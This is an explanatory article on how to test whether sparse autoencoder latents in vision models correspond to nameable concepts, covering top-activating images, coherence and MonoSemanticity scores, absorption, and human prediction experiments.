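# How to test whether a latent in a vision model corresponds to a concept

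## What would it mean for a latent to correspond to a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger network using a few active units from a large set. Each unit is called a latent. Researchers train SAEs on models that recognise or generate images because many of the latents respond to things a person can name, such as stripes, fur or the colour red. Saying that a latent "is" red can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) still lists the precise visual meaning of latents among the field's open problems.

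### Activations, latents and decoder directions

A typical vision model divides a picture, such as one of a woman in a red dress, into a grid of patches. It computes a list of numbers for each patch and revises that list layer by layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list for one patch at one layer is a vector, x, the model's internal state there. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that finds latents from a text query and uses them to edit generated images, works with vectors of 1,152 numbers.

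Reading those numbers one at a time does not get far. A single one may rise for red cloth and also for dogs' ears. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of vectors and letting the directions overlap slightly. If that is right, x is roughly a sum of a few directions, and an SAE is an attempt to recover them. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

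$$z = \phi(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder compares x with one learned template per latent (the rows of $W_{enc}$), and the function φ sets most of the results to zero, leaving z, a long list with few non-zero entries. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of latent i, which measures how strongly the latent responds to this patch. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's decoder direction $d_i$ (column i of $W_{dec}$) and adds the results to $b_{dec}$. Suppose a patch of the dress activates latent 12 at 3.0, latent 870 at 1.5 and no others. The reconstruction is then $b_{dec} + 3.0\,d_{12} + 1.5\,d_{870}$. Latent 12 might respond to red and latent 870 to folded cloth.

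Training adjusts the templates and directions so that the reconstruction is close to x while few latents are active. Xu and colleagues trained dictionaries of 18,432 latents each, sixteen times the length of x. One variety, TopK, keeps only the 64 largest activations for each patch.

Nothing in this procedure uses the concept of red, so the name always comes from somebody who looks at what the latent does. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that an SAE can have everything its designers usually optimise for (more latents than dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions and very few active latents at a time) and still yield directions that no person would recognise as concepts.

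### Comparing a sentence with a picture, and generating one

Giving a latent a name means comparing words with images, and researchers mostly leave this to a shared image-text encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP 2. Such an encoder is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text. Their developers train them together on captioned images, so that a picture and a sentence that describes it receive similar vectors, or embeddings. The usual measure of "similar" is cosine similarity:

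$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a made-up example, the phrase "red dress" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a patch of scarlet silk has (0.8, 0.6) and a patch of grey wall has (1, 0). The phrase's similarity is 0.96 to the silk and 0.6 to the wall, so the silk is the better match.

To compare a latent with a phrase using this formula, we have to collect the patches that activate the latent and embed them in the same space as the phrase. We can't use the latent's decoder direction directly, because it is a vector in the space of the model under study, where "red dress" has no embedding.

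Many of these models generate images by diffusion. A network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a series of denoising steps, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. (Some recent generators need only one step.) If the prompt, starting noise and settings are all held fixed, the model produces the same picture each time, so researchers can test the effect of a single change. For example, they can generate the woman in a dress, then generate her again with steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the internal state at every step. Any difference between the two pictures is the effect of the addition.

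### Four claims in one sentence

Somebody who says "this latent is the concept red" may be asserting any of the following:

1. Resemblance: the images that activate the latent most strongly look alike, in that they show red things.
2. Tracking: the latent is active when red is present and silent when it is not.
3. Production: strengthening the latent while the model generates an image makes things red.
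4. Preservation: strengthening the latent changes little apart from the colour.

If a latent's sixty-four strongest patches all show red dresses, resemblance holds for the concept "red". But the latent may be inactive on red buses and weakly active on purple velvet, in which case tracking fails. The top examples wouldn't reveal this because they include neither buses nor velvet.

Now suppose a better latent is active on red dresses and red buses and on nothing else, so that it tracks red. Its activation depends on its encoder template, but steering uses its decoder direction, which is a different vector. Adding that direction when the image shows a green dress might deepen the folds of the dress and leave it green. Xu and colleagues note that some latents found in language models detect a concept without producing it.

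A direction that turns a dress red may also turn the wall behind it pink. In one example in *D-Scope*, Xu and colleagues steered towards "red dress" with a single latent. When they doubled the steering strength, the dress matched the phrase no better, but the change outside the dress nearly doubled.

So evidence for one claim does not support the next. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several standard interpretability scores for vision SAEs and found that they do not correlate with one another. This could be because the scores measure different properties, or because some of them measure very little.

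### Where false matches come from

A latent can seem to match a concept for reasons unrelated to the concept. The most obvious is the number of latents searched. Someone who searches 18,432 latents for the best fit to "red" will find one that fits fairly well even if none of them represents red. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched latents to human labels of images and found that a larger dictionary, which has more latents, inflates the match score. They therefore subtract the score that the same search reaches on an untrained SAE with random weights.

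Concepts also occur together. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a latent for grass will be active on most photographs of cows and inactive on most photographs of kitchens, and it will predict the label "cow" well. More photographs from the same source will not help separate the two concepts, since the cows in them stand on grass too. Pairs of images that differ in only one thing do help, such as a cow on grass and the same grass without the cow. Klotz and colleagues built sets of synthetic image pairs for this purpose.

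A test can also mislead in a subtler way when the same encoder is used to choose a latent and to score it. *D-Scope* uses SigLIP 2 to pick the latent that best fits the phrase, to measure whether the edited dress fits the phrase, and to decide which steering strength to report. Suppose SigLIP 2 rated shiny cloth as more "red dress" than matt cloth. The search would then favour a latent for shine, and the edit would raise the score by making the dress shinier, even though the dress could stay green. Xu and colleagues disclose the overlap, and they used a different encoder, DINOv3, for their main measure of how alike a latent's examples look. However, their figures for how far steering moves the target towards the phrase all come from SigLIP 2. Comparisons between two methods that share the encoder are less affected than the absolute figures, but one method may still benefit more from the encoder's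 quirks than the other.

### Latents that do not line up with concepts

Even without false matches, latents may not correspond one-to-one with concepts. A polysemantic latent responds to several unrelated things, such as red cloth and dogs' ears. SAEs are meant to fix this problem in the model's own units, but they do not always succeed. Splitting is the opposite case, in which one concept is divided among several latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry" as the dictionary grows. It also reports that an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 had one latent for words beginning with a lowercase l and another for those beginning with a capital L. Splits like these do little harm, because a person can still recognise the pieces.

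Absorption is a worse problem: a latent seems to stand for a general concept but fails to activate on certain instances, because a more specific latent activates instead. Sparsity itself causes this. Let r be the direction for red and s the direction for strawberry, both of length 1 and perpendicular, and assume that every strawberry in the training images is red. A strawberry patch is then r + s. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both to reconstruct the patch, with activations that sum to 2. If the strawberry latent instead has the direction (r + s)/√2, it reconstructs the patch perfectly on its own, with an activation of about 1.41. The second arrangement incurs a smaller penalty whether training penalises the number of active latents or the sum of their activations. The SAE therefore ends up with a strawberry latent whose direction includes some red, and a "red" latent that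 doesn't activate on strawberries.

Chanin and colleagues produced this outcome in a toy model with four known features, then found it in real SAEs. One latent seemed to stand for "starts with S", with a reasonably good F1 of 0.81 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the latent is right when active with how many of the S-words it detects). But it did not activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" activated instead, and switching that latent off reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. These were language-model SAEs, so the results don't show how common absorption is in vision models, but the argument from sparsity does not depend on what the vectors describe.

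If a strawberry latent absorbed "red", the "red" latent would satisfy resemblance because its examples would still look red, but it would fail tracking because it wouldn't activate on red strawberries. The strawberry latent would push pictures somewhat towards red, although nobody who looked at its examples would call it "red".

Splitting may have a further cause in images. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) attributes it to the training objective, which treats the concepts in each patch as independent of those in neighbouring patches. This assumption is false for most things people photograph. A dress, for example, covers dozens of adjacent patches whose internal states depend on one another.

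### What counts as a concept

All of this assumes that "red" is the right sort of thing to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have, and in practice identify it with a description in ordinary language. Klotz and colleagues similarly measure interpretability as agreement with concepts that human annotators have marked. On these views, a latent that fits no description does not correspond to any concept.

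Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, so that some machine concepts have no human name and even the apparently shared ones differ in detail. Their best evidence is from chess. Earlier researchers extracted concepts new to human players from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues recommend new words for such concepts, partly to guard against wishful thinking. A researcher who writes "red-M" for the machine's version of red is less likely to forget that it may differ from the human concept.

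Hewitt and colleagues discuss the reply that existing words suffice if we use enough of them. For example, a latent might stand for "saturated red cloth in warm light", which is clumsy but contains no new word. They grant that such a description may always be possible, but object that it is too cumbersome to think with. The reply seems strong for colours and textures, where the dispute is then mostly about convenience. Whichever side is right, somebody who says that a latent is *red* has already chosen a human word, so human judgements of red are a fair standard for that claim. A latent that fails this standard may still reliably track something else.

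Researchers also disagree about whether to look at single latents at all. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running in a circle and lightness as another dimension, rather than each having its own direction. SAE latents cover such surfaces in overlapping local pieces, using many more latents than the geometry requires. If vision models are similar, "red" would be a region of the surface that several latents share. Each of those latents would fail a test of tracking, even where the SAE as a whole preserves colour well. Steering with one of them would push the internal state in a straight line off the surface, which is how Bhalla and colleagues explain why single-latent steering is so often brittle.

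The natural remedy is to test groups of latents. Klotz and colleagues match a small set of latents to each label, because "striped belly" may divide into one latent for the stripes and another for the belly. These sets consistently fit the labels better than the best single latent. Part of any such improvement is due to chance, though, because there are many more sets than single latents to choose from. A dictionary of 18,432 latents contains about 170 million pairs, so the correction for chance must be larger. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also offers preliminary evidence that sets of latents do not behave as combinations of concepts should. Under controlled changes of meaning, the change in which latents were active did not match the change in the concept as people understand it.

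## What do a latent's top-activating images show?

Researchers usually start with the images that most strongly activate the latent or group of latents they are testing. These top-activating images are easy to collect and judge at a glance, but at best they support the claim of resemblance.

### Collecting the examples

Xu and colleagues describe the collection in enough detail to repeat it. The dictionaries they use for steering come from layer 14 of two image generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. For each dictionary they:

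1. generate 10,000 images from a fixed list of captions that played no part in training the SAE;
2. run the SAE on every patch of every image (1,024 patches per image in SANA-Sprint, 4,096 in Nitro-1-PixArt);
3. find, for each latent, the patch in each image where its activation is highest, and keep that patch as a candidate if the activation is above zero;
4. rank each latent's candidates and keep the 64 strongest, which therefore come from 64 different images;
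5. leave a latent out of later searches if fewer than 64 images produced a candidate.

A person sees an eight-by-eight grid of small crops, each four patches wide. In one SANA-Sprint dictionary of 18,432 latents, 16,232 were active on at least one image and 15,754 on at least 64. About 2,200 never activated, so nobody can name them from top-activating images.

The limit of one patch per image matters because neighbouring patches have similar internal states. Without it, a single large red dress could supply all 64 examples. The grid would look uniform, but nobody could tell whether the latent responds to red, to that fabric or to that one picture. However, the limit also hides weaker responses in the same image. If a latent responds to the dress and slightly less to the lips of the woman wearing it, only the dress appears.

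A latent's top images can depend on how they are selected. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (Lanza, Lee and Wermter, 2026) averages each latent's activation over all 576 patches of an image and keeps the five images with the highest averages. Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on a single ladybird patch in one image, 1 on each of 100 brick-wall patches in another, and 0 on every other patch. The ladybird image averages about 0.02 and the wall image about 0.17, so the wall image ranks higher, but the order would reverse if images were ranked by their strongest patch.

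Lanza and colleagues also hide the patches where the latent is inactive, so that the viewer (in their case another AI model) attends to the patches where it is active. However, they found that blacking out patches made scores from image-text encoders less reliable, so they blur the patches instead when computing scores.

### Coherence, coverage and utilisation

Looking at 64 crops for each of 18,432 latents is not practical, so Xu and colleagues also compute how alike the examples are. They embed each crop with DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions, and scale the embeddings to length 1. The coherence of latent i is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of its J = 64 examples:

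$$c_i = \frac{2}{J(J-1)} \sum_{j<k} e_{ij} \cdot e_{ik}$$

Sixty-four examples form 2,016 pairs. Three examples would form three pairs, and if their similarities were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the coherence would be their average, 0.4.

To score a whole dictionary, they draw 184 latents at regular intervals and average the coherence of those that have 64 examples. The evidence coverage is the share of the 184 that do:

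$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{sampled latents with 64 examples}}{184}$$

A third measure, dictionary utilisation, is the share of latents that were active at least once during the last 256,000 training patches before the SAE was saved. A latent that is never active can't have examples, so low utilisation usually means low coverage.

Coverage can also be low because the test uses too few images, even when the latents are good. Xu and colleagues use only the first 1,000 images, so a latent must be active on at least 6.4% of them. A latent that detected strawberries perfectly would fail if strawberries appeared in only one image out of fifty. One Nitro-1-PixArt dictionary had coverage of 52.2% on 1,000 images, but 98.7% of its latents had enough examples when the collection grew to 10,000.

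They computed these measures for 150 dictionaries, covering two generators, five layers, three kinds of SAE and five ways of preparing the input. They compared them with explained variance, the standard measure of reconstruction:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

An EV of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A TopK dictionary at layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt reached 0.9997 with only 1.5% of its latents, about 280, in use. Its coverage was 0.5%, or one latent out of 184, so there was almost nothing to examine despite the almost perfect reconstruction.

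In all 30 comparisons between layer 2 and layer 26, with everything else the same, the later layer had lower explained variance and higher utilisation. Its coverage was higher in 29 of them and the same in one. Choosing among these layers by reconstruction alone would tend to select the dictionaries with the fewest usable latents.

Coherence can mislead in a similar way, because it leaves out every latent without enough examples. The clearest case involves "centred" SAEs, in which the decoder's constant term $b_{dec}$ starts at the average internal state instead of zero. Xu and colleagues report these medians over the two generators and five layers:

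| Centred dictionary | Median coherence | Median coverage |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.225 | 75.3% |
| JumpReLU | 0.234 | 6.0% |

In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it. A person could inspect only one in seventeen of the sampled JumpReLU latents, compared with about three quarters of the TopK ones, although JumpReLU looks slightly better on coherence alone.

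When coverage is very low, a dictionary's coherence score may come from a single latent. The TopK dictionary with the near-perfect reconstruction had a coherence of 0.155, and two centred versions of it had 0.245 and 0.262. Each of these figures comes from one sampled latent, so the large difference is only weak evidence that centring improves coherence.

Coherence scores depend heavily on the encoder. For centred TopK at layer 26 of SANA-Sprint, the same crops scored 0.246 with DINOv3 and 0.730 with SigLIP 2. The choice of encoder can also change which dictionary scores higher. At the same layer of Nitro-1-PixArt, the scores were 0.223 and 0.792, so SANA-Sprint's dictionary scores higher with DINOv3 but lower with SigLIP 2. The Nitro-1-PixArt crops are half as wide, which may partly explain the reversal. A coherence of 0.73 means little without the score for randomly chosen crops as a baseline.

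### The MonoSemanticity score

Sixty-four is an arbitrary number, since a latent for koalas may have fewer good examples and a latent for sky may have thousands. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a number by using every image in a large set and giving more weight to those that activate the latent strongly. They work mainly with CLIP's image encoder and give the SAE one vector per image, so there are no patches to select.

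Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) starts by rescaling a latent's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled activation on image n $\tilde{a}_n$. The weight of a pair of images is the product of their activations, $r_{nm} = \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m$, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings from a separate encoder, usually DINOv2. The printed formula for N images is:

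$$MS = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n} \sum_{m \neq n} r_{nm}\, s_{nm}$$

Suppose three images have activations of 1, 0.5 and 0. The first and second have a similarity of 0.8, the first and third 0.2, and the second and third 0.1. Only the first pair has a nonzero weight, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and it contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The printed formula divides this by the number of pairs, which gives 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

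The text of the paper, however, describes the score as an average weighted by activation. A weighted average divides by the total weight:

$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n} \sum_{m \neq n} r_{nm}\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n} \sum_{m \neq n} r_{nm}}$$

This gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The two versions differ by a factor of six in this example and by far more in practice.

The scores Pach and colleagues published fit only the weighted average. In the widest SAE on CLIP's last layer, about 22.5 of the 49,152 latents are active on each image, so an average latent is active on about 23 of the 50,000 test images. These form roughly 250 of the 1.25 billion image pairs, so the printed formula, which divides by all pairs, would give a score that rounds to zero. But Pach and colleagues report an average of 0.13 and a maximum of 1.00 for this SAE. Chiaburu and colleagues say they implemented the version that divides by all pairs.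 If their code does, their MS values are not comparable with the earlier ones.

### Raw neurons and SAE latents

The following scores are for CLIP's last layer and Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested groups of latents that must each reconstruct the input on their own. The scores use DINOv2 as the encoder. The last column is calculated from the reported sparsity, assuming 50,000 test images.

| Units scored | Number of units | Average MS | Highest | Lowest | Images per average latent |
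|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| SAE, same width | 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1,300 |
| SAE, 4 times wider | 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 320 |
| SAE, 16 times wider | 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | −0.07 | 80 |
| SAE, 64 times wider | 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.12 | 23 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are much more focused on single concepts than the model's own neurons. In their user study, people compared two sets of top images, and their judgments of which set was more focused mostly matched the score. However, the figures for raw neurons should be interpreted cautiously.

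A raw neuron has a positive or negative value on nearly every image. After rescaling, most images get a weight well above zero, so the score is close to the unweighted average similarity of all image pairs. That average is about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with CLIP ViT-B, and raw neurons score almost exactly the same. A raw neuron whose strongest images all showed parrots would therefore score about the same as one whose strongest images had nothing in common.

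*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) confirms this on vectors that describe places on Earth. Raw dimensions and the components found by the standard statistical methods PCA and ICA all scored the same as a hypothetical unit with equal activation everywhere. So the gap between 0.01 and 0.82 partly reflects the difference between units that are always on and those that are mostly off. In the same study, even SAEs with a frozen decoder, whose directions never change in training, exceeded the hypothetical unit's MS by 64–87% as much as trained SAEs did.

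A maximum score of 1.00 probably comes from a latent that is active on only two near-identical photographs, not from an ideal latent. A score that rounds to 1.00 requires images with nearly identical DINOv2 embeddings, and a varied photo collection contains few of those. For comparison, a latent for close-ups of koalas scores about 0.9.

The lowest scores show that the wide SAEs do contain latents with very few images. If a latent is equally active on n images, the sum of their n unit-length embeddings has a squared length of n + n(n − 1) × MS. A squared length can't be negative, so:

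$$MS \geq -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

A score of −0.12 is therefore possible only if n is at most 9. (With unequal activations, the same limit applies to the effective number of images, $(\sum \tilde{a}_n)^2 / \sum \tilde{a}_n^2$.) The score of at least one latent in the widest SAE comes from a handful of dissimilar images out of 50,000. A latent with only a few images can easily get an extreme score in either direction by chance.

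Searching more latents also raises the maximum by itself, so *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* treats maxima as comparable only between dictionaries of equal width. The average in the table peaks at four times the layer's width, then falls below its value for an SAE of the same width as the layer. The widest of the four SAEs therefore has the best single score but the worst average. Wider SAEs still have more latents above any given score, because they have more latents altogether.

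### Similar images and shared concepts

Coherence and MS both measure whether an encoder represents images similarly, which is not quite the same as whether the images share a concept. A perfect latent for "red" would activate on dresses, buses and strawberries, which have little in common apart from their colour, so it could easily score lower than a latent for a particular model of bus.

In an experiment on photographs of plants and animals, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with five nested levels and looked up where each latent's sixteen top-activating images fell in the tree of species. Latents in the last level tended to cover narrower branches than those in the first, and their average MS was 0.24, compared with 0.06 in the first level. A latent with a low score may therefore be broad without mixing unrelated things.

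The scores also depend on how many latents the SAE may use at once, and a researcher can nearly always raise the MS by accepting a worse description of the model. Going from 50 active latents per image to one raised the average MS from 0.07 to 0.37 but reduced the variance the SAE explained from 74.9% to 31.3%.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no separate encoder. It treats two images as similar if many of the same latents are active on both, using a measure from the psychologist Amos Tversky. If A and B are the sets of latents active on the two images, the measure is:

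$$T(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + \alpha|A \setminus B| + \beta|B \setminus A|}$$

Two images that share three latents and each have two that the other lacks would score 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6 when α and β are both 0.5. A latent's score is the average over pairs of images that activate it. The idea is that a latent for birds' wings should appear together with latents for beaks and feathers. This removes the dependence on DINOv2 or CLIP, but we now judge the SAE by its own latents. A latent for "red" would still score low, since a red bus and a strawberry share few other latents.

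### What the strongest examples leave out

In Xu and colleagues' study, a TopK dictionary has 64 active latents per patch, so an average latent is active on about 35,600 patches across 10,000 SANA-Sprint images. The grid shows only the 64 patches where the latent activates most strongly, fewer than one in 500 of them.

Images that activate the latent more weakly may show something else. For example, a latent could activate at 8 to 10 on red cloth and at 2 to 3 on dogs' ears. If at least 64 images contain red cloth, the top 64 won't reveal the response to ears. The weaker activations still matter, because the decoder adds a smaller amount of the latent's direction for them too.

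MS includes these weaker activations, which can change the score a lot. Suppose ten images with similarities of 0.9 to one another activate a latent at 1, and a hundred unrelated images, with similarities of 0 to one another and to the first ten, activate it at 0.1. The ten strongest images have a coherence of 0.9, but the MS is only 0.21 because the many weak pairs together outweigh the strong ones. Somebody still has to look at the hundred images, because the score can't distinguish images with another meaning from varied images of the same concept.

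Top-activating images also can't include instances of the concept that the latent misses. If absorption keeps a "red" latent from activating on strawberries, few people who look at its top images will notice that strawberries are absent.

Top-activating images also don't reliably show whether several latents share one concept. Pach and colleagues compared the sixteen top-activating images of every pair of latents in one SAE. Only about 16,000 of 75 million pairs had any image in common, which they take as a sign that latents respond to different concepts. But they used ImageNet, which has around 1,300 training photographs for a typical category. If two koala latents each had sixteen top images drawn at random from 1,300 koala photographs, they would have no image in common about four times out of five.

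Finally, the examples depend on the dataset, both because some concepts, like cows and grass, occur together in it and because an SAE can fit one dataset and fail on another. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on three image collections together and measured the fraction of variance it left unexplained. This was about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet, which both contain small pictures of everyday things, but about 1.93 on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Anything above 1 is worse than always predicting the average vector.

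The same SAE reconstructed some unseen datasets poorly. Chatzoudis and colleagues set a limit on reconstruction error that 99% of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images met, but only 0.09% of a set of aircraft photographs did. A latent will still have top-activating aircraft images, and they may even look alike, but the SAE doesn't accurately reconstruct the model's activations on them. The reconstruction error on a dataset is therefore worth checking before interpreting its top-activating images.

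### Sampling across the activation range

The obvious remedy for the hidden weaker activations is to look at some. We divide a latent's activations into bands, draw patches at random from each band, mix them up and ask somebody who doesn't know the bands which ones show the concept. The results might look like this for an imaginary "red" latent with 35,600 active patches:

| Activation | Patches in band | Red in a sample of 20 | Estimated red patches |
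|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 to 7 | 3,000 | 18 | 2,700 |
| Below 3 | 32,400 | 4 | 6,480 |

The 64 strongest examples would all be red, but only about 26% of all active patches are. Above an activation of 3, 91% are red, so "red when the activation exceeds 3" would be a reasonable description of the latent. Samples of 20 are small, so a careful study would draw more from the lowest band, where most of the uncertainty lies. It would also choose the threshold on one set of images and check it on another.

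Drawing such samples takes little extra work, since the SAE has already computed the activations. Pach and colleagues announced a benchmark that includes, for every latent in their user study, its activations on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which is enough data for this sampling.

Instances that the latent misses are harder to find by sampling. More than ten million patches in the SANA-Sprint collection do not activate our imaginary latent. If one in a hundred of these is red, the latent misses about 100,000 red patches, roughly ten times as many as it detects, but a random sample of 20 non-activating patches will usually contain no red ones. Finding the missed patches requires images in which someone has already marked what is red.

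## Can people predict a latent's behaviour from its example images?

If a latent's example images all show red dresses, the latent may respond to red, to dresses or to folded cloth. A viewer who has understood the latent should be able to predict which new images will activate it. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this kind of exercise forward simulation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). A person sees an explanation and an input, then tries to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

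Many of the experiments tested channels of convolutional networks, a long-established design for image classifiers, rather than SAE latents. A channel responds to one learned pattern at every position in the image, and researchers average its activation over the positions to get one number per image. The experimental method works for any unit with an activation, including SAE latents.

### The two-alternative test

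Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, devised the test that later studies adopted. A typical trial goes like this:

1. The participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen, and nine that activate it least on the other.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle. One strongly activates the unit and the other does not.
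3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the unit, and says how confident they are.

Somebody who guesses will be right half the time. But accuracy above 50% doesn't prove that the examples helped, because the two new photographs may give the answer away by themselves. Some participants therefore do the task without any examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the difference:

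$$\text{Utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people are right in 24 of 30 trials with the examples and in 15 of 30 without them, the utility is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Unlike judgements about whether the examples look alike, predictions can be checked against the network's activations. Suppose the nine examples are red dresses, and the new photographs show a red bus and a blue dress. Someone who thinks the latent stands for "red" will choose the bus, and someone who thinks it stands for "dress" will choose the dress. Both would have agreed that the examples look alike, but only one of them can correctly predict the latent's behaviour.

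This advantage depends on the choice of new photographs. If one shows another red dress and the other a grey wall, both people will choose the dress, and we can't tell which of them understood the latent. Most of the published results come from easy pairs like this.

### Photographs and synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues wanted to evaluate feature visualisation, then a popular way of showing what a unit responds to. The method starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. The resulting synthetic image is meant to contain only what activates the unit, whereas a photograph also contains unrelated details.

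They tested channels throughout Inception V1, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and included strongly activating photographs only as a baseline, but participants did better with the photographs than with synthetic images. The ten participants were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with no examples. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, and people who knew such networks well did no better than laypeople. With one example instead of nine, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images, so a single picture is a poor basis for naming a unit.

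The researchers deliberately made the task easy by taking the new photographs from the most extreme activations, to estimate the best performance the examples could support. The 92% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy we should expect on ordinary photographs.

Defenders of feature visualisation could reply that the test missed the method's main strength. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can't show which of the two activates a unit, but a synthetic image might. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with occlusions. They took a strongly activating photograph and made two copies, each with a square of plain colour covering a different part. One square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible, the other as little as possible.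 Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more strongly.

This is a better test of whether somebody has separated a concept from its usual surroundings. A person who has seen nine cows on grass must decide whether covering the cow or covering the grass matters more. The study involved 323 crowd workers and two experts, who were the first two authors. The following table compares the main results of the two studies:

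| Task | No examples | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | about 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Choose between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 60% | 68% | 66–67% |

Participants who saw no examples reached 60% accuracy, presumably because covering the main object usually lowers the activation more than covering the background. Synthetic images raised accuracy by only about eight percentage points, and photographs helped almost as much. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, which should have shown participants what to look for, but accuracy stayed in the same range. People can apparently learn to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about which part of those images it responds to.

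Geirhos and colleagues showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) that synthetic images made by feature visualisation can also mislead. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) offers one explanation. Feature visualisation searches for the single image that produces the highest activation, and that image may be very unlike those the network normally processes. Adding rules to make the image look more natural doesn't solve the problem, because the image then partly reflects those rules.

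### Less extreme photographs

A larger network might have clearer units because it has room to give each concept its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

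More than 1,900 crowd workers took part, and thirty people saw each unit. Checks for inattention left 76,000 usable responses from about 133,000 trials, so the results describe careful participants. With photographs, participants were around 80% accurate for all nine networks. Their accuracy was no higher for any other network than for GoogLeNet, and it was slightly lower for the newest designs.

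A follow-up experiment on two of the networks matters more for naming latents. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same examples but replaced the extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance.

A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection does. But in a collection of a million images, about 10,000 others activate it more strongly, and the examples come from the very top of that group. People who had seen only those examples learned a description that worked much less well even at the 99th percentile.

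Units that people understood well in the easy version of the test were not reliably understandable in the harder versions, so we can't use the easy version to decide which units are safe to name. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder versions were unfair because the photographs that activate a unit less strongly might form a separate group with a different meaning. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a second peak, which makes a separate group less likely but doesn't rule it out. A unit that responds strongly to red cloth and weakly to dogs' ears could also have a smooth distribution if the two ranges of activation overlapped.

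### Adapting the test to SAE latents

These difficulty levels don't apply directly to sparse latents. In the widest SAE from the previous section, an average latent is active on about 23 of 50,000 images, so a photograph at the 99th percentile doesn't activate it at all. For such a latent, the percentiles should cover only the images that activate it.

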